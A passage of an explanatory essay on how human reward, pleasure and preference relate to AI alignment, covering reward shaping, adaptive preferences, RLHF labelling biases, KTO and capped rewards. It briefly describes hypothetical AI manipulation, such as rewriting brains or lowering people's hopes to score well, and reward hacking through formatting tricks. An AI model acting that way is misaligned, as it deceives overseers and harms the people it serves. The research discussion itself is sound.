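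In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and his colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus some milder pain. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one. They seem to have chosen by how they remembered the trials, and the longer one had ended less painfully.

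That looks like a mistake, but people can also give up happiness knowingly. In surveys published in 2012, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people to imagine choosing between options such as two jobs. One job paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and the other paid $140,000 but allowed only six. People said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers usually matched. Where they differed, people's choices also reflected other things they expected, such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status.

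The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers measured predicted, not experienced, happiness. But bad predictions can't explain the mismatch, because people chose options that they themselves expected to make them less happy. Someone who takes the job she expects to enjoy less, because it lets her support her parents, hasn't obviously made an error, yet an AI that maximised her happiness would overrule her.

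### Values as what the brain has learned

Choices can also be misleading evidence of what people value, which is one reason some researchers look for values inside the brain. In a task Sotala describes, children point at one of two trays and receive the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, although they understand that this gets them fewer. A model that assumes people choose what they prefer would imply that these children prefer fewer treats.

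Sotala also argues that a bare list of preferences gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once held that landowners owned all the air above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Landowners lost little that mattered to them, and everyone gained a new way to travel. To foresee that this change was acceptable, an AI would have to know why people wanted to own the air.

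In his theory, the brain groups situations that have led to reward into concepts, which acquire positive or negative feelings. These feelings spread to related concepts, much as learned value spreads back to earlier cues. Someone attacked on a street may later feel afraid just thinking about walking there. A concept can also keep its appeal after the original reward has gone, so people can come to value friendship or honesty for its own sake. An AI that had mapped a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them could estimate how the person would judge a situation nobody had faced before.

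Such an AI might rewrite the person's brain to produce more reward. To prevent this, Sotala proposes applying the person's values to the AI's own actions as well, so that the AI shouldn't do the rewriting if the person would object to it. He bases his theory mainly on "liking", because things people want without liking resemble compulsions, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also admits that the theory doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, as when an addict takes a drug while wishing not to want it.

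Another proposal identifies a person's preferences with the output of a *critic*. In many reinforcement learning systems, an actor selects actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. On this view, when someone imagines the result of a plan, the brain's critic estimates how good it would be. The critic can use any concept the rest of the brain has learned, so it could respond to freedom as well as to fruit juice. If the proposal is right, researchers would have a single place to look for a person's values, and engineers could build AIs whose values were easier to inspect and adjust. But most of the evidence comes from animals waiting a few seconds for food or drink, so applying it to abstract concepts like freedom is an extrapolation.

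### What the critic makes of heroin

Heroin would strongly activate almost anyone's reward system, yet most people don't want to take it. People who object to the proposal conclude that the reward system alone leaves out part of what a person values. Someone's aversion to heroin depends on what they have learned over a lifetime. Much of that learning may be stored in the actor, which shapes habits and plans, rather than in the critic.

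Defenders reply that the critic evaluates the whole expected outcome, not just the high. Suppose it scores the high at +50 and the later withdrawal, debt and broken friendships at −200. The total is −150, so the person avoids the drug. If the person doesn't think of those consequences, the score is +50 and they may take it.

This reply works for someone who has never tried heroin. It shows that the objection depends on confusing reward with learned value, since a drug can produce a large reward when taken and still have a low learned value beforehand. A recovering addict is a harder case. A familiar street corner may remind them so vividly of the high that the critic's total is positive for ten minutes, even though they have spent years trying to stay clean. To say that this person really values abstinence, we have to prefer the estimate they make on a calm afternoon to the one they make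 on the corner, and the critic provides no basis for that preference.

(Researchers disagree about how far "wanting" explains heroin addiction in particular. Some argue that opioid use doesn't depend on the dopamine systems involved, while Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, defend the view that their theory covers it.)

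A more flexible proposal treats reward as evidence about a person's values, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the weather. You would ignore the reading if you knew someone was holding a lighter under the thermometer. Similarly, a person who knows that a drug caused a burst of pleasure needn't conclude that the drug is worth having. This explains how people can discover what they value by trying things, and why many would refuse a lifetime of direct brain stimulation. It also means reward isn't the final standard, because something else has to determine which rewards to trust. The natural candidate is endorsement, meaning the person's own considered judgement.

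### Whether people have one reward function

Butlin proposes that a target of alignment is acceptable only if a life that scores highly on it is good for the person living it. Innate reward functions meet this requirement better than one might expect. A life with a high reward score would contain plenty of food and little injury or illness. If people get the most social reward from real friendships, it would contain those too. And if progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some psychologists and computer scientists think, it would also involve gaining knowledge and skill.

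But Butlin also gives reasons for doubt. The brain generates its own reward signals from what it perceives, so an AI might produce a high score by stimulating the brain directly. If pleasure is the same thing as reward, a high score might also come from something like the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user any experience they like while their body floats in a tank. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good.

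People may also have no single reward function, because they seem to learn values through several systems. In rats that lack sodium, for instance, one route in the brain may produce a desire for salt before another does. If each system used a different reward function, an AI would have to decide how to weight them, and it couldn't determine the weights from any recording.

Butlin cites Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield for the more radical possibility that reinforcement learning is the wrong model. In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), they point out that rewards in the natural world don't come with numerical values. They suggest that animals compare their current state with the state they are aiming for, along several dimensions, and value whatever brings the two closer.

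Suppose a hiker is climbing toward a summit. Each step up is valuable to her until she decides she would rather be home for dinner, after which the same step takes her the wrong way. A recording of reward in her brain would show which goal she was pursuing, but not whether she was right to drop the other one, which matters more for an AI meant to help her.

### Pleasure as a loan

If reward and pleasure are evidence, interpreting them requires knowing how they work. Dayan suggests that "liking" is the brain's early estimate of something's long-run worth, which later information can cancel. Sweetness, for example, is a quick sign that food is nutritious. Signals from the gut about the food's nutritional value arrive much later, after the animal has done many other things that might have caused the benefit.

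Engineers face the same problem when a machine gets its reward only at the end of a long task. They sometimes add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called *shaping*, but this can backfire. In one early experiment, a simulated cyclist got a bonus for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The engineer gives each situation s a number, φ(s), called its potential. On moving from s to s′, the learner receives an extra reward of

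F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When we add up these extra rewards over a whole course of action, discounting later ones, the intermediate potentials cancel, as learned values did in the sum of prediction errors:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

Here T is the number of steps. If the potential is 0 at the end, the total is −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every plan gains or loses the same amount, so the plan that was best without shaping is still the best. This also holds for a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γ^T then approaches 0 as T grows.

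The converse of the theorem also holds. No other kind of bonus for moving between situations is guaranteed to preserve the best plans in every environment, apart from changes that only rescale the original reward (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

Dayan illustrates the idea with three foods that differ in sweetness and nutrition. The table uses his numbers and ignores discounting. The potential rises when the animal tastes the food and returns to 0 once the signal from the gut has arrived.

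| Food | Pleasure of the taste | Taken back at digestion | Nutrition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet, not nutritious | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly sweet, fairly nutritious | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Without the repayment, all three foods would score 2. In Dayan's simulation, the learner was quickly attracted to the very sweet food, but that food's learned value later fell to 0. The unsweetened food gained value slowly and ended with the highest value. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested this exact prediction. But researchers have let animals lick one substance while a tube delivers another into the stomach, and the results suggest that what reaches the gut largely determines how much animals go on to consume.

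The early guess helps by speeding up learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the learner's estimates at φ instead of 0. An animal born with a taste for sugar is therefore much like one that has already learned a little about which foods are worth eating.

A pleasure counts as shaping only if the learning system later subtracts it, so that the best plan stays the same. If a taste gives 2 units of reward and then merely fades, the animal has gained 2. The subtraction needn't feel like a loss. With the fairly sweet food, the −1 arrives together with nutrition worth 1, so the prediction error is 0. Only the food that tasted better than it was produces a negative error. Keramati and Gutkin's model never subtracts the taste bonus, which is why their simulated animals overeat.

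The potential can also change during learning. Animals that fall ill after a meal often come to dislike its taste, even if the food didn't cause the illness. Bahrpeyma describes an extension of the theorem in which the best plans stay the same despite such changes, as long as the learner subtracts the old potential when it leaves a situation and adds the new one when it arrives in the next. So a pleasure could adapt over time without changing which choices are best in the long run.

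An AI that added up someone's moments of pleasure would then be counting reward that is later subtracted. But the theorem only guarantees that the best plan for the underlying reward stays the best, and in Dayan's example the underlying reward is nutrition. Most people offered a choice between a good dinner and an equally nutritious paste would take the dinner, and they wouldn't change their minds on learning that taste evolved because it helped their ancestors find nutrients. They value the pleasure of eating for itself, even though it began as a hint about nutrition.

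Dayan also considers a version with no underlying reward, in which the body tracks something like its own expected lifetime and every reward is a change in that estimate. Under the conditions of the theorem, these rewards would not favor any choice over another. If the estimate is 0 at death, its changes add up to the same total over a long life and a short one. For signals to rank one life above another, at least one of them must not be canceled by later signals.

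### Contentment with too little

If pleasure can't settle what someone values, asking which life they endorse may not settle it either, because people's endorsements can also adapt. The political theorist Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops preferring the grapes only because it can't have them. Philosophers call such preferences *adaptive*.

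The economist Amartya Sen argued that this makes contentment a poor measure of deprived people's well-being. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers near Calcutta but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. Sen thought the widows were, if anything, more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger about this until a government programme taught them that things could be different. Then they began to demand better services.

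An AI that learned from these women's ratings before the programme would have put clean water low on its list. An AI that could influence people might find it easier to lower their hopes than to dig a well. Both AIs would look successful by the measure they were using.

An animal's prediction error can be zero even when its life is terrible. Suppose a man tortures a kitten all day, every day, and says that it no longer matters because the kitten must be used to it. Almost nobody would accept this, for two reasons. First, the kitten probably isn't used to it. People adapt only partly to many misfortunes, and pain may have a fixed component that no amount of experience removes. Pain also keeps drawing an animal's attention. Second, even if the kitten really had stopped resisting, that would show that it had given up expecting anything else, which is no evidence that the torture had become harmless.

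### The risk of paternalism

If we discount some people's preferences because they have adapted to their circumstances, someone has to decide which preferences to discount. Many disabled people say that they value their lives as they are, and others dismiss this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has pointed out that this dismissal assumes that disability makes a life worse, which is what the disabled person is disputing. An AI that reasoned in this way could discount any testimony that conflicted with its designers' idea of a good life.

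Adaptation alone can't disqualify a preference, because everyone's preferences adapt to what is available. Someone raised in a large city may love crowds and find villages dull, and someone raised in a village may feel the opposite. A rich person's taste for private schools depends on circumstances as much as a poor person's acceptance of a long walk to fetch water does. A test that singled out only the poor person's preference would be measuring something else.

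A better test is to tell people the facts and let them choose again, as with choices learned by trial and error, but here the alternatives must also be within their reach. The women who learned about clean water changed their minds. If a deaf person knows about cochlear implants, could have one for free and still declines, that decision has passed the same test, and an AI has no good reason to overrule it. The test leaves the decision to the person while allowing for the possibility that deprivation has distorted their judgement.

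It can't settle every case. Some people can't judge an alternative until they have lived it, and living it may change them so much that their later approval proves little. A woman who has never been allowed to work might dread a job, take one and then be glad of it, but she might also have become content had she stayed at home. Adaptation would influence her judgment either way. An AI can still treat offering her a job differently from imposing one. If she turns down a job she would have hated, the offer has done her almost no harm, and she can accept it next year. But if the AI pushes her into the job because it has decided that her contentment isn't real, she suffers the consequences if it is wrong.

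A kitten can't compare lives or approve of the one it has, so anyone who cares about its welfare has to rely on how it feels and what it tries to escape. The same is true of infants and of some people with severe dementia. In these cases, liking and wanting matter much more as evidence of welfare, even though both can mislead.

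## What comparison labels record in RLHF

RLHF depends on large numbers of judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. A person makes each judgement on a particular occasion, usually just after reading other answers. A reward model trained on these labels could therefore learn an answer's value relative to those the annotator had just read, whatever happens in the annotator's brain.

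### Gaps without a level

*From Approximation to Emergence* proves that in RLHF, a developer can add one constant to the Bradley–Terry scores of all answers to one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, without changing any predicted choice. Suppose two answers to a medical question score 1 and 3, and two poems written for another prompt score 5 and 6. Subtracting 10 from both poems' scores gives −5 and −4, which fit the labels just as well. So the developer can't learn from the labels whether the higher-scoring poem is better than the higher-scoring medical answer, or whether any of the four is good.

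This does little harm if the AI only has to pick the best answer to a given prompt. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model then only needs to rank the answers correctly, which other formulas can also do.

The missing level matters more when improvements on different prompts compete. Suppose one version of a chatbot corrects a factual error in the medical answer and another improves the style of the poem. If everyone prefers each new answer to the old one, the two sets of labels look the same, although most people would care more about the error. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only such comparisons can reliably find the model people like best. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for an improvement, which puts different improvements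 in the same unit. Models trained with these judgements did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. Money is an imperfect unit, though, because a rich annotator may pay more than a poor one for the same improvement.

Developers could also ask for a rating out of 100, which would supply a level if annotators always used the scale in the same way, but they don't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The same dataset had 44 cases where someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35. They attributed 25 of these to people having no real preference, since a greeting gives them little to judge. But a shifting standard could produce the same ratings, because a greeting may look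 poor after a page of useful advice and faultless on its own.

In a second dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. This may be partly due to the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent. Removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would produce a better reward model.

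Comparisons remove the simplest kind of drift, in which a change in an annotator's standard shifts all her ratings by the same amount. Suppose she gives 50 points to an answer that just meets her standard, and adds or subtracts 10 for each unit of quality above or below it. With a standard of 2, answers of quality 1 and 3 get 40 and 60. If her standard rises to 4, the same answers get 20 and 40. Both ratings are lower, but the difference between them is still 20.

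### When a reference point changes the gap

The drift no longer cancels if falling short of the reference point counts for more than exceeding it by the same amount, as in prospect theory. In the next table, the annotator judges the same two answers, but each unit below her reference point counts double.

| Reference point | Felt value of quality 1 | Felt value of quality 3 | Gap | Better answer wins |
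|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 4 | −6 | −2 | 4 | 98% |

A developer who fitted the Bradley–Terry model to each row separately would infer three different gaps in quality, although the answers are the same in all three. Pooling equal numbers of labels from each row would give a win rate of 94% and a gap of 2.7. That gap depends partly on what the annotators had been reading.

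The better answer wins in every row, but errors in the size of the gap can still put answers in the wrong order when the reward model has to link answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose answers A, B and C have qualities of 3, 1 and 4. Annotators with a reference point of 4 compare A with B, and the fitted gap is 4. Annotators with a reference point of 0 compare C with B, and the fitted gap is 3. The reward model then puts A above C and predicts that A will win 73% of the time, although C is better and anyone with these preferences would usually choose it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that if no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce people's choices exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developer sampled.

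Strong preferences make this worse, because small changes in a win rate near 100% imply large changes in the reward gap. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), answer A beats answer C 99% of the time and answer B beats C 98% of the time, so A should beat B about 67% of the time. A reward model that learns 99.99% instead of 99% for A against C will predict that A beats B 99.5% of the time. One that learns 98.01% will predict 50%.

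The win rates alone don't show that a reference point is responsible. When both answers fall below the reference point, every difference doubles, which has the same effect on win rates as an annotator choosing twice as consistently. Labeling errors could also produce the table. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) assume that people first choose according to a Bradley–Terry model and that some labels then flip, with a probability that depends on the example. If the better answer would win 98% of the time without errors, flipping 3% of the labels gives 95%, and flipping about 10% gives 88%. A developer who corrected for these supposed errors would infer a gap of 4 in every row, twice the actual difference in quality. Telling these explanations apart requires varying what annotators see beforehand.

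### Judging behaviour against the best achievable

When an AI acts over many steps, annotators often compare short clips of its behaviour. The usual model assumes they prefer the clip that contains more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall. In the other, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because the car hasn't hit the wall yet, but most people would prefer the second.

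Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best achievable. If chance plays no part and later rewards count in full,

regret = V*(start) − [reward during the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the most reward the AI could still collect from a given situation. Suppose the first car could have earned 50 at the start, earns nothing during the clip, and can now do no better than a crash worth −50. Its regret is 100. The second car could earn at best 40, loses 1 for the scrape and can still earn 41, so its regret is 0.

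For a single step, regret is V*(s) − r − V*(s′). This is a reward prediction error with the sign reversed, γ set to 1, and V* in place of the learned value. Unlike learned value, which falls if rewards stay poor, V* stays the same when an AI drives badly for a month or an annotator gets used to it. Regret therefore gives people a reference point without assuming that they adapt.

The regret model can also distinguish some reward functions that a model that sums rewards cannot. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length, so the model that sums rewards fits the labels equally well with either reward function. But the AI now gains 1 point per step and would do best by never reaching the goal. Under the regret model, the two reward functions predict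 different labels because they make different behaviour optimal.

Comparison labels can also hide whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose an AI can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss is worth -10. It should gamble if a win is worth 11 but not if a win is worth 9. In both cases, people who compare the *results* will rank a win above safety and safety above a loss, so their labels don't show whether the AI should gamble, just as Ana's ranking of Rome, Paris and home couldn't show the size of her preferences. The labels will differ between the two cases if people compare the *decisions* instead.

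To test the model, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for each move. Fifty people then gave 1,812 judgements of pairs of clips. On held-out judgements, the regret model assigned people's choices an average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported losses.) The regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often from small datasets, while both models did so with large ones. The improvement was modest, and people had learned the exact value of every outcome in the game.

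The difference between the two models matters less for ordinary chatbots, because an annotator who compares two single answers is judging one step, and the models usually make the same predictions about one step. It may matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

### Changing the annotators instead of the formula

Developers can also try to make people judge in the way their formula assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the same kind of delivery game. When people were shown each clip's total reward or its regret, their choices moved towards whichever measure they saw. Training people to work out the number themselves also had an effect, in groups of ten. In a new spaceship game, those trained to use total reward still did so more than untrained people, but those trained to use regret were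 no closer to the regret model than untrained people. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired them out. Untrained people were also already fairly close to the regret model.

The easiest change was to the wording of the question. Each group of nine people answered one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes shifted choices significantly towards its intended model. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to make people think about expected results shifted their choices towards the regret model instead. The groups were very small, but everyone had learned the same rewards, so the wording had an effect because people were answering different questions, not because they wanted different things.

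Annotators may also judge behaviour by what they think the AI can do. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one. To account for the annotator's belief about the AI's ability, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) replaces V* with the reward the annotator expects that AI to collect.

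The first experiment simulated annotators who labelled the behaviour of an AI crossing a grid with cliffs. When half the AI's moves were random, labels from an annotator who knew this led to an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 from one who assumed the AI had perfect control. When the AI did have perfect control, labels from an annotator who knew this led to an average of 7.9, compared with 3.5 from one who expected half the moves to be random. But when 10% of moves were random, labels from an annotator who assumed perfect control led to a higher average (3.1) than labels from one who knew the true rate (1.5).

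Before comparing quicker drives with more cautious ones, some participants in an experiment watched a simulated car drive well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The result is suggestive evidence that annotators consider the AI's abilities, and a developer could easily act on it by showing them a representative sample of what the AI currently does.

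### Prospect theory in the loss function

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds a version of prospect theory directly into training. It needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, not a comparison. As *ToolRec* (2026) sets it out, an answer's value is

σ(r − z) if the answer is good, and σ(z − r) if it is bad

where σ is the logistic function. Here r measures how much more likely the trained model is to give this answer than the original model was, and z is the reference point. Training minimises one minus this value, multiplied by a weight that can differ between good and bad answers.

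A good answer with r = 1 has a value of 0.73 if z is 0 and 0.27 if z is 2. But z is roughly how far the trained model has moved from the original model on average, not what the annotator expected or had just read. KTO therefore wouldn't correct the three rows of the earlier table, even though its formula contains a reference point. The separate weights don't have to represent loss aversion either. *SLIME* (2026) notes that developers can use them to handle datasets with many more bad examples than good ones.

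*SLIME* also reports that KTO has matched or beaten methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO's good results could come from its simpler labels or from the way it weights examples, so they are weak evidence that annotators have the value function in its formula. *ToolRec*, a paper on suggested queries for on-device assistants, says KTO's main advantage is that it works without paired data. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) argues that KTO relies on strong assumptions.

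### Order, anchors and lost labels

People often change their minds about which answer is better, even when nobody tries to influence them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect that rate if each person chose their usual favourite 80% of the time, independently each time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Judgements of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

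People can also fail to recognise their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They noticed only 9% of the time. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that a preference is stable. The original labels could still be right, because people gave them before the switch, and some explanations still matched the answer they had really chosen.

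Wu also reversed training labels at random and found that this barely changed accuracy on ordinary tests. If the better answer wins 95% of the time, reversing one label in six lowers this to 80%. That halves the gap in scores, from 2.9 to 1.4, but the better answer still scores higher, so the ranking still counts as correct. Halving the average gap took reversing about 16% of labels in the smaller of Wu's two reward models and about 33% in the larger. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps did much more harm than reversing the 30% with the largest. The labels with the smallest gaps are the close calls, which a change of context could most easily reverse.

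*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 312 people. Seeing a number shifted their estimates towards it more when it came before the relevant information than when it came after. On average, estimates were 51% of the way from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came second. This gives developers a reason not to show RLHF annotators another person's score before they have read the answer, although the experiment didn't test RLHF labelling.

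Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove these problems. In Wu's tests of fifteen language models, nine almost always objected when told they had chosen the other answer. But for four models, objecting depended heavily on seeing their earlier reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice 52% of the time instead of 1.5%. When someone openly pressed the models to reconsider, they gave in about 91% of the time in the median case.

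Language models can also favour whichever option comes first. *Utility Engineering* (2025) treats this as a sign of indifference, because a model forced to choose between options it ranks about equally may keep answering "A". The effect shrinks in larger models, and averaging over both orders largely removes it.

Changes in the wider context are harder to remove by averaging. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two deployment contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47, unlike the monkeys' steady exchange rate between juices. The models' rankings were least stable for subjective matters such as human life and animal welfare. Prompts without context often gave unusual results rather than average ones, so a developer can't assume that a judge's answers to a neutral prompt show what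 it would prefer in other contexts.

### Language models that prefer the best of a bad pair

AI judges may also repeat a specific human bias. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave language models a text version of the learning experiments in which people chose 4 over 6. Eight slot machines came in fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The models saw a record of every payout and then chose between machines from different pairs.

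GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose a machine that had been the better of its pair over one that had been the worse of its pair, even though the second machine paid $3 more. The bias grew when each line of the record included how much more or less one machine had paid than the other. With that information, Llama-2-70B picked the $33 machine over the $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs. Asking the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing eliminated the bias.

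A larger study by the same researchers, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), used five tasks, four models and 1,200 runs. Stating the comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82%, but lowered it on new pairs from 77% to 73%. The models showed a relative-value bias in four tasks when the comparisons were stated and in two when they weren't. The bias also appeared in the internal activity of a model that had learned only to predict text.

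These models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's are far more capable, so the size of the bias may have changed. But limited memory for past trials can't explain the bias, because the models could see every payout when they chose. Dopamine neurons can't explain it either, because language models have none. We therefore can't infer much about the mechanism from the fact that an annotator, human or artificial, makes relative choices.

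### Changes to how developers collect labels

The behavioural evidence best supports changing how developers collect labels. They should randomise the order of answers, record what each annotator saw beforehand, and repeat some comparisons a few days later. If an AI has to weigh improvements on different prompts against each other, developers also need judgements that link those prompts, such as how much each improvement is worth. For long tasks, they could ask annotators separately which result was better and which decision was better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the two answers can differ and both be useful. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing, but buying the ticket may still have been a mistake.

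Adding a reference point to the reward model needs stronger evidence, which a developer could get from a simple experiment. Half the annotators would read a run of poor answers and the other half a run of excellent ones, then everyone would compare the same pair. If the better answer's win rates were 88% and 98%, about 95 independent judgements per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 95% and 98% with the same probability would take about 570 per group. If the rates differ, the developer could include recent answers in the model of the annotator while keeping the quality of each answer fixed. The AI would then learn to attribute the change in win rate to the excellent answers the annotator had been reading, rather than to a larger gap in quality between the two answers being compared.

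None of these changes depends on dopamine data. If an annotator's standards rise during the afternoon, her labels need the same correction whether or not her dopamine neurons adapt to recent rewards.

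## Bounded and homeostatic objectives for the AI itself

After building a reward model, a developer trains the language model to score well on it. Some researchers would first cap the scores, or give the AI a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximise. A bounded objective can be the right choice even if human wants have no ceiling, because a learned reward is least reliable at its extremes, where the reward model was trained on few examples. Another argument is that human wants are bounded too, but whether people's preferences are bounded is a separate question from whether an AI's objective should be.

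### Why a cap can help

Suppose a chatbot can answer in one of two styles. The careful style always scores 2 points more than a reference answer. The flashy style scores 10 points more than the reference on 30% of prompts and 1 point less on the rest. The last column of the table uses the sigmoid σ, the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

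| Style | Average score | Average with a cap of 5 | Average after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Flashy | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.49 |

Training on the plain scores favours the flashy style, and either kind of ceiling favours the careful one. Which style is better for people depends on how many of the flashy style's 10s are genuine. Suppose people's preferences have no ceiling, so a genuine 10 is worth the full 10 to them, but a false 10 is worth −5. The flashy style is then better only if more than about 93% of its 10s are genuine. A developer who doubts that should use the cap, whether or not human utility is bounded.

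The cap is a drawback when high scores are accurate. The sigmoid maps scores of 10 and 20 both to almost exactly 1, so the AI has hardly any incentive to find the answer that scores 20.

### Sigmoid and log-sigmoid rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a ceiling from what they wanted training to achieve. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and they wanted training to multiply the original model's probability of giving each answer by the chance that the answer is good. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, at a weight of 1, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by e^u, where u is its reward (and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1). The reward therefore has to be the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good:

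u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the answer's score and r_ref is the reference answer's score. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on plain scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by about 10, while training on u multiplies it by only about 1.01. The smaller change seems more sensible, since few readers would notice the difference between two such answers and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

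This reward has a maximum of 0 but no minimum, much like the drive in the homeostatic model of thirst. It is nearly linear well below the reference, so the AI keeps its full incentive to improve bad answers.

The transformation also changes how two goals combine. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their untransformed scores have the same sum, but with the transformed scores, training favours the first answer by a factor of about 1.8 because it is more likely to be good in both respects.

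Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For any given amount of drift from the original model, models trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons than those trained on the plain reward, according to two separate AI judges. Models trained on the plain reward also relied more on tricks, such as writing everything as a list or telling people to consult a therapist or lawyer.

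Subtracting r_ref alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse. Bradley–Terry scores can shift by a different constant for each prompt, so a ceiling at a fixed score might be far too low for one prompt and have no effect on another. For helpfulness, the researchers set r_ref separately for each prompt, at a level that about 15% of the original model's answers would exceed.

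Fu, Zhao and colleagues drop the logarithm in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) and use σ(r − r_ref), which has both a floor and a ceiling. They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An AI judge then compared its answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning, so a 50% win rate means no change.

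| Reward in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

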